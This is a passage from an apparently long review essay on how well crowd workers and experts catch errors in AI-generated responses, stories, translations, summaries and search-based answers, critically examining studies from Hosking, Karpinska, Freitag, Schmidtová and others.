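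The last column also understates how often individual workers noticed errors, because an error that only one worker in four noticed disappeared in the vote. If each response had four annotators, as in the first experiment, and they noticed errors independently, a single worker would have noticed about 18% of errors in assertive responses rather than 9%, about 30% in ordinary ones rather than 21%, and about 55% in cautious ones rather than 57%. Single workers would still have missed most errors in ordinary and assertive responses.

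Complex language didn't have the same effect. Workers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Assertive responses also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 across the responses. This is weaker evidence than the error rates because, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, good responses may simply strike people as assertive. Workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a response that someone thinks is good will often seem persuasive, which makes this explanation more likely. Refusals may also contribute to the correlation, because they were common among the cautious responses and people disliked them.

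### Carelessness, satisficing or inability?

Careless clicking can't produce this pattern. A worker who isn't reading marks errors at the same rate whatever the tone, but these workers marked three times as many in cautious responses as in assertive ones. They also nearly matched the researchers in judging whether a response was relevant to the request. In assertive responses, the workers found irrelevant material 3.9% of the time and the researchers 5.3%. In cautious ones, both found it 14.6% of the time.

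Valuing other qualities over accuracy doesn't explain why the workers missed errors either, because the workers marking errors only had to say whether a response contained one. They could mark a false statement and still give the response five out of five.

That leaves satisficing and an inability to recognize the errors. Inability must account for some of the missed factual errors, since few people know what a sloe is, and looking it up cost the workers money. But it is a poor explanation for the missed inconsistencies with the request. A worker can check whether a summary changes a figure by reading the article on the screen. The workers still found inconsistencies in only 2.6% of assertive responses, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. The difference was smaller for cautious responses, where the workers found them in 8.5% and the researchers in 14.6%.

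Repetition is easier to spot than inconsistency, because a reader can see it without checking any other text. The workers found it in 1.2% of assertive responses, and the researchers found it in 10.5%. People may disagree about how much repetition counts as an error, and the researchers' figure represents only about six responses. But the results for inconsistency and repetition both suggest that many workers were satisficing, which here means that they read enough to get an impression of the response, based on its confident tone, and then answered the detailed questions from that impression.

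Response length could also explain part of the rise from 9% to 57%, even if workers did not trust confident language. The cautious responses tended to be short, and if workers spend about the same time on every response, they can check a larger share of the claims in a short one. Length alone would not explain why workers marked more errors in the responses that contained fewer. Some of the extra marks may have been false alarms, prompted by a hesitant tone in correct responses.

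Calling the researchers "experts" also needs some care. Hosking writes that they had "a vested interest in the study" and therefore took the time to check each output. They were more motivated than the workers, but they also knew what they hoped to find and could not be blinded to which responses sounded confident. If they expected workers to miss errors in assertive responses, they might have looked harder for errors there. Annotators from outside the project would have provided a better standard.

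### Plain wording is persuasive enough

Later studies of tone use different tasks, so none repeats this experiment. They do help interpret one of its uncertain results, the small difference between ordinary and assertive responses.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated tone from content. They recruited bilingual participants on Prolific, 45 for each of three languages paired with English, and gave them hard geography questions such as the capital of Kiribati. The participants saw only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the opening was strongly confident, they relied on it about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They relied less on hedged openings and most on plain ones such as "The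 answer is...", which express no particular confidence.

If that carries over to crowd work, expressions of doubt would make workers more suspicious, while extra confidence would add little to their existing trust. That would fit the error rates above, where the clearest contrast is between cautious and assertive responses. Most chatbot responses state things plainly, so workers would start out trusting nearly every response they judge. However, the study can't show whether people notice errors, because the participants never saw an answer that could be wrong.

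Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, did test wrong outputs. They used recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI system chose one and placed it. The 210 participants judged whether the system had picked the right piece, in most conditions without seeing the board. Participants who saw only the system's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell them from correct ones. Other participants saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and also expressed doubt when the placement was wrong. They accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the correct ones.

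The researchers had added those expressions of doubt themselves, knowing which placements were wrong. When they instead added them according to the model's own uncertainty, which predicted its errors poorly, participants deferred to the doubt without making better decisions. People evidently respond to expressed doubt whether or not it is justified. Crowd workers may therefore prefer a wrong response without hedging to a correct one with honest hedging. Reward models commonly have the same bias, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

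Attentive people don't necessarily become more sceptical with practice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer two-option reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The first experiment had 140 students, and the researchers excluded the 14 who failed any of three attention checks. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Across the experiments with this feedback, models that had always been wrong persuaded people 21% of the time, compared with 67% for models that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, so people had not learned which model to trust.

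Being talked out of an answer is different from overlooking an error in a text, but a crowd worker who is rarely told which responses were false resembles the participants without feedback. Paying workers for accuracy might not be enough to change this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence even when they had money at stake.

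In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes rewarded responses for fluency, length and apparent completeness, the same features that led them to miss factual errors. This also looks like satisficing, with length as one of the cues, as in Wu and Aji's ratings. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that workers preferred longer responses, until repetition became a problem.

### When people know which statements are false

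In all these experiments, the judges had to find the errors themselves. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) asked what people prefer when the response identifies its own false statements. They ran four experiments on Mechanical Turk with 300 participants in total.

In two experiments, participants chose between a response with its false statements marked and the same response without the marks. In the other two, they chose between a confident falsehood and an admission that the model didn't know the answer. One experiment of each kind also required participants to judge whether the statements were true.

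| Preference | No assessment of truth required | Assessment required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked falsehoods over marked ones | 61% | 51% |
| A confident falsehood over "I don't know" | 69.6% | 68.25% |

The abstract describes the preferences as slightly lower but still high when participants had to assess the truth. That is accurate for the choice between a falsehood and "I don't know", but the 51% result for the unmarked version is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so that experiment showed no detectable preference.

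The 61% doesn't clearly show that people notice errors and care more about other things, because both versions contained the same false statements. Anyone who compares the two learns from the marks what is false, and can then reasonably prefer the version that is easier to read. If participants had knowingly valued something else above accuracy, asking them to think about the truth shouldn't have changed their choice much. The apparent fall to 51% suggests that some of them hadn't been thinking about accuracy at all.

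In a related experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested a general warning about false content instead of marks on particular statements. The warning made readers "dislike" more of the false content but had almost no effect on what they "liked" or shared.

The preference for a falsehood over "I don't know" is larger and persisted despite the extra question. It resembles Anthropic's election example, in which reward models scored the wrong answer higher than an honest "I don't know". But it is evidence of different priorities only for participants who knew the answer was false. Someone who assesses a false statement may conclude that it is true and therefore find it more useful than no answer.

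The paper also makes mistakes in reporting these two experiments. In the results table for the experiment without the assessment, the labels are the reverse of those in the text, so the table implies that 69.6% preferred "I don't know". The table is probably mislabelled, since most people preferred the falsehood according to both the text and the abstract. The published totals for the experiment with the assessment don't match.

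Participants also said that they valued accuracy, which seems inconsistent with deliberately preferring falsehoods. Some may have said so because it sounded respectable. Others may have meant it and still found "I don't know" unhelpful, especially if they expected they could check a wrong answer later. A clearer test would pair a correct response with a more detailed false one, tell people which is false, and ask them to choose.

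## Stories and translations: crowd workers compared with teachers and translators

Researchers were paying crowd workers to rate stories and translations before chatbots were common, and several tested whether those ratings could be trusted. Their studies measured working times and collected ratings from professionals who had to point to every error they penalized.

### Stories rated by workers and English teachers

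Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rate short stories. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. For each prompt, they used up to 150 words from a Reddit user's story and up to 150 words from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Raters scored grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each story, and each was paid $0.20 per story.

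Each cell gives the average for the human stories, followed by the average for GPT-2's. The first column has ranges because Karpinska and colleagues repeated the human-story task on three days with different workers.

| Quality (human / GPT-2) | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, both stories together | Teachers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.83 / 3.82 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
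| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 4.38 / 3.73 |
| Relevance | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.82 / 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 | 3.48 / 2.99 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time rated GPT-2 about as highly as the human writers. When other workers saw a GPT-2 story and a human story together, they rated GPT-2 clearly lower on everything except grammar. The teachers did too, although they saw the stories one at a time.

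The teachers had the advantage of having read more stories, although the abstract presents the result as a difference between workers and teachers. The same three teachers rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 of GPT-2's, so they knew what a good story looked like. The workers who rated only GPT-2's stories had seen none of the human ones. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated one or two.

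The text of the paper also overstates the workers' ratings of GPT-2. It gives them as 4.11 for coherence and 3.71 for relevance, but in the table those are the ratings for human stories.

### How long the workers spent

Mechanical Turk records a working time for each task, but the figure is too high for workers who keep several accepted tasks open in different tabs. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker who averaged 360 seconds per story according to Mechanical Turk actually averaged 22, with a median of 13.

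The stories averaged about 135 words and punctuation marks. Finishing one in 13 seconds means reading about 600 words a minute, close to the speed Brysbaert cites for scanning a text for particular words. In that time, the worker also had to read the prompt and choose four ratings. A worker who averages 22 seconds per story earns about $33 an hour, while one who takes 70 seconds, as the teachers did for the human stories, earns about $10.

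On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and the share ranged from 20% to 72% across the experiments. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 42% of *workers*, which differs because the fastest workers often rated the most stories. Forty seconds is a lenient limit, since an average reader needs more than half a minute just to read the story.

The measure may also count some careful workers as fast, since someone who reads ten stories in ten tabs and then submits them all would have a median of a few seconds. But the fast workers did judge differently. Karpinska and colleagues report the effect of removing them for one of the three days. The average coherence of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, and grammar rose from 3.86 to 4.04. Workers agreed with one another least on that day, so the effect may be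 smaller on the others.

Stricter screening didn't help much. When Karpinska and colleagues required an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from fast workers. They blame this on clients' reluctance to reject work, citing an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

Random clicking could explain much of the difference between the teachers and the workers who saw both stories. Suppose two-thirds of the workers' ratings matched the teachers' and the other third were random, with an average of 3. The workers' coherence rating for GPT-2 would then be (2 × 3.73 + 3)/3, or 3.49, close to the actual 3.39. The same calculation comes within 0.1 of the workers' ratings of coherence, relevance and likability for both kinds of story. This doesn't prove that a third of the ratings were random, because workers who read everything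 but avoided the ends of the scale would produce a similar pattern. Still, random clicking is a better explanation here than for Wu and Aji's results, where the preference for longer responses hardly weakened.

Random ratings alone can't explain why workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished GPT-2's stories from human-written ones. Even with a third of the ratings random, GPT-2 should have scored about 0.85 lower on relevance, but the actual difference was at most 0.27. Evidently, these workers also had trouble because they had nothing to compare each story with.

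That supports using pairwise comparisons, which always give the judge a second text. But GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences, which is easy to see next to a story that doesn't. Current models rarely do this in 150 words, and a worker can't tell which of two fluent answers has the wrong date just by seeing them together.

Published studies rarely report working times, and Karpinska and colleagues found them in only one of the 45 papers they surveyed. Professional judges may cost less than researchers assume. To have 200 stories rated, Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 on Mechanical Turk and $187.50 to the teachers. They then repeated the experiment for $262.50 with certified teachers from Upwork, who also rated the human stories higher.

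### Marking every error in a translation

A single score for a translation doesn't show which errors the judge noticed. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark each error. They used news articles from the 2020 competition at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. For both English to German and Chinese to English, they compared ten translations of the same articles, including some by people.

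Their scheme is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from an earlier European project. The translator highlights an error in the text, chooses a type, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or spelling, and then a severity. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader. A minor one leaves the meaning intact but makes the text less clear or less pleasant to read. Each error adds points:

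| Error | Points |
| --- | --- |
| A segment too garbled for the translator to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a preference for another style | 0 |

A segment is one or more sentences. If it contains a mistranslation that changes the meaning (5 points), an awkward phrase (1 point) and the wrong style of quotation mark (0.1 points), it gets 6.1 points. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so the score can't exceed 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which gave stable rankings that still separated the systems.

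Crowd workers and a second group of professionals rated the same translations on a simpler scale, from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Their ratings are the fairest comparison because both groups used the same scale. Ranks out of ten are in parentheses.

| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error points per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *English to German* | | | |
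| Best human translation | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| Human paraphrase of an existing translation | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) | 2.99 (10th) |
| *Chinese to English* | | | |
| Better human translation | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Other human translation | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
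| Professionals' favorite machine translation | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| Crowd workers' favorite machine translation | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh, though the differences among their top seven were tiny.

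The crowd workers gave nearly everything about 5 out of 6. For English to German, they rated the best human translation almost the same as the professionals did, but they rated the worst machine translation 1.5 points higher than the professionals did. Random clicking would have pulled all their ratings towards the middle of the scale, so it can't be the main explanation. They must have missed errors, forgiven them or given high ratings out of habit.

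Most of the errors the crowd workers didn't penalize were errors of meaning. In English to German, accuracy errors account for about two-thirds of the difference in points between human and machine translations, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar, for about a tenth. A judge has to understand the original to catch a mistranslation. Freitag and colleagues used native speakers of the target language, but a native speaker of English may not read Chinese well. Many of these workers may have missed errors because they couldn't understand the original well enough, rather than because they rushed.

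Freitag and colleagues also found that WMT's original ranking agreed poorly with the error points. In their abstract, they attribute that ranking to crowd workers, but crowd workers rated only the Chinese-to-English translations, and they compared each one with a separate human translation instead of the Chinese text. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. The English-to-German raters, who were researchers and translators, may share this preference, since they ranked the human paraphrase last.

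Professionals also differ from one another. The strictest of the six who marked errors in the German translations gave 45% more penalty points than the most lenient. Freitag and colleagues estimate that reliably ranking translation systems takes about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

### Who judges translations now

Earlier studies had made crowd ratings seem good enough for translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those studies used older, weaker systems, so their findings may not carry over to better ones. Workers can easily tell a garbled translation from a readable one, but they have much more trouble choosing between two readable translations when one of them changes the meaning.

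WMT has since turned to professionals. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators judged the systems, working from whole documents. They used MQM for two language pairs. For the others, they used Error Span Annotation, a simpler scheme in which annotators mark errors as major or minor without naming the type.

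Professional judgment is expensive, which limits how many systems receive it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that 36 teams took part in WMT25 and that the organizers could typically afford human evaluation for 18 systems per language pair. The automatic ranking was final for the other systems.

Researchers now check the professionals' work too. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators reviewed error markings made by themselves, other translators or automatic systems. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) applies Error Span Annotation to several translations at once, which could give judges the kind of comparison that helped Karpinska's workers.

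A small evaluation suggests that being a native speaker isn't enough to judge translations reliably. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), a study of a language of northeast India, three people rated 50 translations for meaning and fluency. The two with linguistic training agreed well (a kappa of 0.67), but their agreement with the untrained native speaker was only 0.13. Because only one rater was untrained, the low agreement could reflect that person's habits rather than a lack of training.

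Crowd workers still mark errors in other kinds of text. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues recruited workers on Prolific to find errors in short reports, such as weather forecasts, that language models had written from data. The researchers admitted only workers who did well on a qualification task. Language models made mistakes at about the same rate as these workers when they did the same task, although they agreed only moderately with human annotators. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available.

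### Guessing whether a person wrote it

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether 780 Mechanical Turk workers could tell machine-written text from human writing. Each worker saw five passages, taken from stories, news articles and recipes. Workers who saw human writing mixed with GPT-2's identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, the figure was 49.9%, no better than guessing.

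Carelessness is a weaker explanation here, because the workers had to explain their answers. Across all their experiments, Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of participants for explanations that were vague, copied from the task or inconsistent with the rating. When the model was GPT-2, the remaining workers correctly identified whether a person or the model had written a story 62% of the time, so at least some of them were reading the stories.

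Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 experiment by topic. The most common topic was spelling, grammar or punctuation, with 45 comments. Workers used these cues in opposite ways. One took a missing comma as a sign of a human author because "a computer would know better". Another thought that no bot could have written text with proper grammar and punctuation.

Short training had little effect. Some workers first read instructions that recommended looking for repetition and factual errors and warned that spelling, grammar and style could mislead, and they were right 52% of the time. Others practiced on three examples and saw the correct answers, which raised accuracy to 55%, the only statistically significant improvement. A third group practiced on pairs of human and machine texts and reached 53%.

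The examples did change what workers looked at: the share of their reasons that concerned content rose from 25% to 50%. Workers also became more confident, answering "definitely" about 65% of the time instead of 50%, while their accuracy rose much less.

Long experience with language models seems to work better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), four people who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of machine-written articles but mislabeled 53% of human-written ones as machine-written. Five frequent users identified 93% and mislabeled 3%. They knew which words and phrases chatbots overuse, while the inexperienced judges suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. The groups are tiny, and recognizing a chatbot's style is a different skill from finding its mistakes.

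### Do people notice bad spelling and grammar?

Judges who don't penalize a language error may have missed it, forgiven it or taken it as a sign that a person wrote the text. Together, these studies help to distinguish between these explanations, but none of them planted language errors, so none measures how many the judges missed.

In a pilot study by Clark and colleagues, 22 crowd workers mentioned spelling and grammar far more often than 11 graduate students in language technology did. The students were more likely to mention repetition, factual accuracy and common sense. But a comment about grammar doesn't show that the worker found a real mistake, especially in text as fluent as GPT-3's.

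Crowd workers rated the stories' grammar lower than the teachers did, at about 3.9 compared with 4.5, so the ratings don't show that crowd workers are lenient about grammar. But neither group saw a difference in grammar between GPT-2 and the human writers. Both wrote mostly grammatical sentences, so there were few errors to catch. Even the teachers disagreed about what counts as an error, with one marking slang down and another accepting it because it suited the prompt.

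The best evidence that people see language errors and forgive them comes from the professional translators, who had to highlight an error before they could grade it. In the Chinese-to-English translations, they classed 69% of accuracy errors as major, compared with 18% of grammar errors and 5% of spelling errors. The definitions encourage this, because they class an error that leaves the meaning intact as minor. But Wu and Aji's experts, who had no such definitions, similarly marked misspelled responses down for language but hardly at all overall.

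There is some basis for treating misspellings as a human trait. In the same Chinese-to-English translations, the human translations lost 0.107 points per segment for spelling errors and the machine translations lost 0.071. But Clark and colleagues had asked their workers who wrote the text. A worker choosing the better of two responses has no obvious reason to favor one for seeming human, so this association probably explains few of the errors that workers fail to penalize in preference data.

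Wu and Aji's crowd workers barely marked down misspellings, even when scoring language. They more likely missed the errors because they were rushing than noticed and forgave them. A worker who gets through a story at 600 words a minute is unlikely to notice that "whenever" is missing a letter.

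## When workers are asked to find the errors: summaries and search-based answers

Several other teams have asked crowd workers to find errors in summaries and answers to search questions, or to say whether such texts are accurate. Some workers missed errors, and others marked errors that didn't exist. As with Hosking's error markers, different priorities can't explain the missed errors, because looking for errors or judging accuracy was the task. The most favorable results come from a study that didn't ask about factual accuracy.

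### A view of the Hudson River from Dubai

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied hotel "highlights" at trivago, a hotel search company. A language model writes these brief summaries to show what is special about a hotel. The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific to check 496 highlights against the hotels' descriptions. Workers marked the wrong words and chose a type of error. "Incorrect" text contradicts the description, "misleading" text takes something out of context, and "non-checkable" text adds something the description doesn't mention, such as that pets are welcome.

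The researchers took more care than most. They ran three pilot studies to test the instructions, the mental effort and the time needed. Workers earned £8 an hour, plus another £4.60 an hour if they passed two attention checks. The study cost almost £800 in total.

In one of the checks, the description places the hotel a five-minute walk from the Mall of the Emirates and a half-hour drive from Dubai's airport, but the highlight mentions "wonderful views across the Hudson River to New Jersey and Liberty Island".

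Only 24% of the workers passed the checks. If passing meant catching both errors, the pass rate for a single check may have been higher, but it averaged at most 62%. Hosking's workers passed an easier check 97% of the time. In another task with hotel highlights, workers only had to say whether the whole text contained a hallucination (an invented claim), a contradiction, both or neither. About two-thirds of them passed a single check, so workers seem to have done worse when they had to mark the exact words, though the checks weren't the same.

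The description names Dubai, so workers should have been able to spot that a view of the Hudson River was false. Most of those who failed probably hadn't read both texts properly. Some may have marked the false view but failed because they also marked correct text. Schmidtová and colleagues don't say how they scored such answers.

### Errors that weren't there

Many workers marked too much. The company's experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 20 for each type of error, and found no error in 32.

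Poor attention can cause false alarms as well as misses. To be sure that a claim is non-checkable, a worker has to read or search the whole description and confirm that the claim isn't there. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't find a claim quickly marked it as an error, even though the researchers had encouraged them to search with Ctrl+F. This would be a form of satisficing, in which workers skim the source and assume that it doesn't contain a claim they didn't see. Over-marking was worse with longer descriptions, which fits this explanation.

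The number of errors a worker catches is a poor measure of attention by itself. A worker who marks half of all statements at random will catch about half of the errors. If one statement in ten is false, about nine in ten of that worker's marks will be false alarms.

False alarms also inflate the measured error rate. Workers marked errors in 42% of the highlights. If about half of those marks were wrong, the true rate could be nearer 20%, although errors the workers missed would raise it.

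Two workers marked each highlight, and their marks rarely coincided. Schmidtová and colleagues measured the overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of marks match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. It was 0.34 for long descriptions and 0.28 for short ones, and lower when a match also required the same type of error. Overlapping marks aren't necessarily right, because two workers who both fail to find the same fact may mark the same correct statement. This could explain why the score was slightly higher for long descriptions even if workers over-marked those more.

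Some of the 32 false alarms may be differences of opinion. Whether an attraction 10 km away is "close" is debatable, and the experts worked for the company whose summaries they judged. GPT-4o also over-marked, marking about three-quarters more passages per highlight than the average worker did, often for nonsensical reasons.

### Short texts and a yes-or-no question

Mechanical Turk workers made the opposite mistake in a simpler task. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), they judged whether the second text in each of 400 pairs was factually consistent with the first. The pairs came from four published datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. Three workers judged each pair, and each had to explain their answer briefly.

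The researchers read every submission and rejected 49.2% of them, often because the explanation was meaningless or copied from the task. Even among the accepted submissions, agreement was only 0.07 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

These workers called too many pairs consistent. About 63% of the pairs are inconsistent according to the datasets' original labels, but the workers, by majority vote, called only 24% inconsistent. Even when all three workers called a pair consistent, they were wrong at least 37.9% of the time.

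The original labels also contain errors, and the study's main purpose was to find them. Nahum and colleagues had several language models judge the pairs. Two of the researchers then reviewed the pairs where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either judgment. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, a paraphrase that changed a man's twin to his "twin father" was originally labeled consistent.

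The two researchers also missed things. Their agreement on these difficult pairs was a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their answers and 0.85 afterwards. Of the answers they changed, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one of them had found a problem the other had missed. So even motivated readers with both texts in front of them overlook inconsistencies, though the crowd workers did much worse.

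The paper's comparison between workers and models is less fair. It contrasts the workers' kappa of 0.07 with GPT-4's 0.71, but the GPT-4 figure measures one model's agreement with itself across four prompts. When four different models were compared with each other, the kappa was 0.52. The corrected labels also favor the models, because Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, even if the label and the models were both wrong.

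The reviewers at least didn't know what the models had answered. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), by contrast, reviewers saw the models' detailed reasons and mostly sided with the models over the human annotators. Seeing those reasons may have swayed them.

Workers could usually judge the second text by reading the first, so a lack of knowledge explains little here. The high rejection rate suggests carelessness. Workers who wrote acceptable explanations may have used the same shortcut as the hotel workers, skimming the source for familiar words. An inconsistent statement often repeats most of the source's words, so a worker who skims will find them and accept the statement. With a long hotel description, a worker who skims may miss the relevant sentence and mark a true statement as an error.

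### False answers to search questions

Answers to search questions are harder to check because the evidence isn't on the screen. For *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues prepared four versions of the answer to each of ten questions. One question asked how to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. Two versions correctly recommended Mendoza in Argentina, one with a link to a source and one without. The other two recommended Penedès in Spain, which doesn't produce Malbec, one without a source and one with a link to a page about wine tours there.

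Each of the 96 Mechanical Turk workers saw one version per question and rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, its factual correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their overall satisfaction. After each answer, they had to pick the best of three one-sentence summaries, and the researchers rejected anyone who failed more than three times out of ten. The researchers discarded only 10 of 133 submissions across this and a second experiment, so most workers had evidently read enough to know what the answers were about.

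Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users can't recognize factual errors. In the text, they report that correctness had no statistically significant effect on any rating, but their table gives p = 0.014 for its effect on perceived correctness, below their own significance threshold of 0.05. With 960 ratings, that p-value means correctness explains only about half a percent of the variation in perceived correctness. The effect may also be due to chance, because the researchers recruited 60 of the 96 workers after analyzing the results from the first 36, which can make p-values misleadingly low. At most, then, workers rated true and false answers slightly differently on average.

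Correctness affected the ratings more for some questions than for others, so the average result might have been different with another ten questions.

Missing or invalid sources had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. Half of the answers had no source, and another quarter had an invalid one. Yet only 21 of the 960 written comments mentioned a missing source, and 11 mentioned an invalid one. Workers could open the links, but the researchers didn't ask about the sources because asking would have prompted workers to check them.

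In the second experiment, 27 workers judged whether answers to broader questions, such as how Watergate affected Nixon's legacy, covered different viewpoints. They gave clearly lower ratings to answers that presented only one side. Readers can often notice a one-sided answer from the text alone, but they need to know about Spanish vineyards or look them up to catch the false wine advice. Given this difference and the attention checks, carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the missed factual errors.

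The workers probably couldn't recognize the errors without looking things up, and they had little reason to do so. Most said they were unfamiliar with the topics. They earned $3 for ten answers, a rate the researchers based on an hourly wage of $7.25, which allowed about two and a half minutes to read each answer, rate it and write a comment. The errors are easily detectable, as the researchers describe them, only for someone who checks or already knows the subject. Workers who said they knew a topic were no better at separating true answers from false ones, although self-reported knowledge is only a rough measure of actual knowledge.

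### A better result: CrowdRAG-25

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion about crowd workers in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Their collection, CrowdRAG-25, includes 47,320 human judgments of such answers. For each of 65 topics, they compared six answers of about 250 words. People and GPT-4o each wrote three of these, one as a bulleted list, one as an essay and one as a news article.

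Prolific workers compared two answers at a time, with five workers for each pair. They answered seven questions, including which answer covers more aspects of the topic, which gives more detail, which is easier to follow and which is better overall.

Agreement was low at first, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gienapp and colleagues then used a statistical method called MACE to estimate each worker's competence. Removing roughly the weakest quarter of workers raised alpha to 0.41, and also removing the fifth of pairs that were hardest to tell apart raised it to 0.48.

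Part of that increase is automatic. MACE has no correct answers to compare with, so it estimates workers' competence from how much they agree with one another, and removing those who disagree is bound to raise agreement. The researchers also set aside the hardest pairs, which they identified as those where workers failed to reach a majority. But they had a sound reason to do so. When three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs, their own alpha was 0.03, so the answers in each pair may have been equally good.

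Other checks gave good results. Agreement was about the same in the first and second halves of the session, which suggests that the workers didn't tire, and it hardly depended on which answer came first. The workers also distinguished between the questions. Their choices on breadth had a correlation of 0.57 with their choices on detail, but only 0.18 with those on ease of reading. Wu and Aji's workers, by contrast, hardly distinguished accuracy from helpfulness.

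Five workers' answers to one question about one pair cost about $0.30. GPT-4o's judgments cost less than half a cent each but agreed with the workers' combined verdicts only slightly better than chance, with an alpha of about 0.1. Gienapp and colleagues attribute the low agreement to GPT-4o, and they may be right, since its answers to the seven questions mostly followed one general preference. However, low agreement doesn't show which side was wrong, and the only expert judgments cover the 30 pairs on which nobody agreed. The comparison is also weak evidence about newer models.

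CrowdRAG-25 is good evidence that crowd workers can compare answers on breadth, detail and readability, but not that they notice factual errors. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and agreement with the sources, which would have required a detailed comparison with the retrieved documents. For "topical correctness", workers judged only which response better answered the query.

The workers may not have read everything. They spent an average of 100 seconds per pair, while an average reader needs about two minutes for 500 words. The researchers rejected sessions that averaged less than 20 seconds per answer, but a fast reader could get through only about half of an answer in that time. Skimming may be enough to judge how much an answer covers, but it makes a single wrong date easy to miss.

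### What made some tasks easier

The studies used different workers, texts and measures, so a comparison can only suggest which features of a task mattered.

| Task | Where the evidence is | Workers per item | Minimum record of approved work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark errors in a hotel highlight | In a description, sometimes long | 2 | Over 90% approval | Many false alarms |
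| Judge whether two texts are consistent | In the first text, often short | 3 | 50 tasks, 97% approval | Near-chance agreement |
| Rate the accuracy of a search answer | On the web or in a linked source | 24 | Over 5,000 tasks, over 97% approval | Almost no difference between true and false answers |
| Compare the breadth and clarity of two answers | In the answers themselves | 5 | 500 tasks, over 99% approval | Moderate agreement once the weakest workers are removed |

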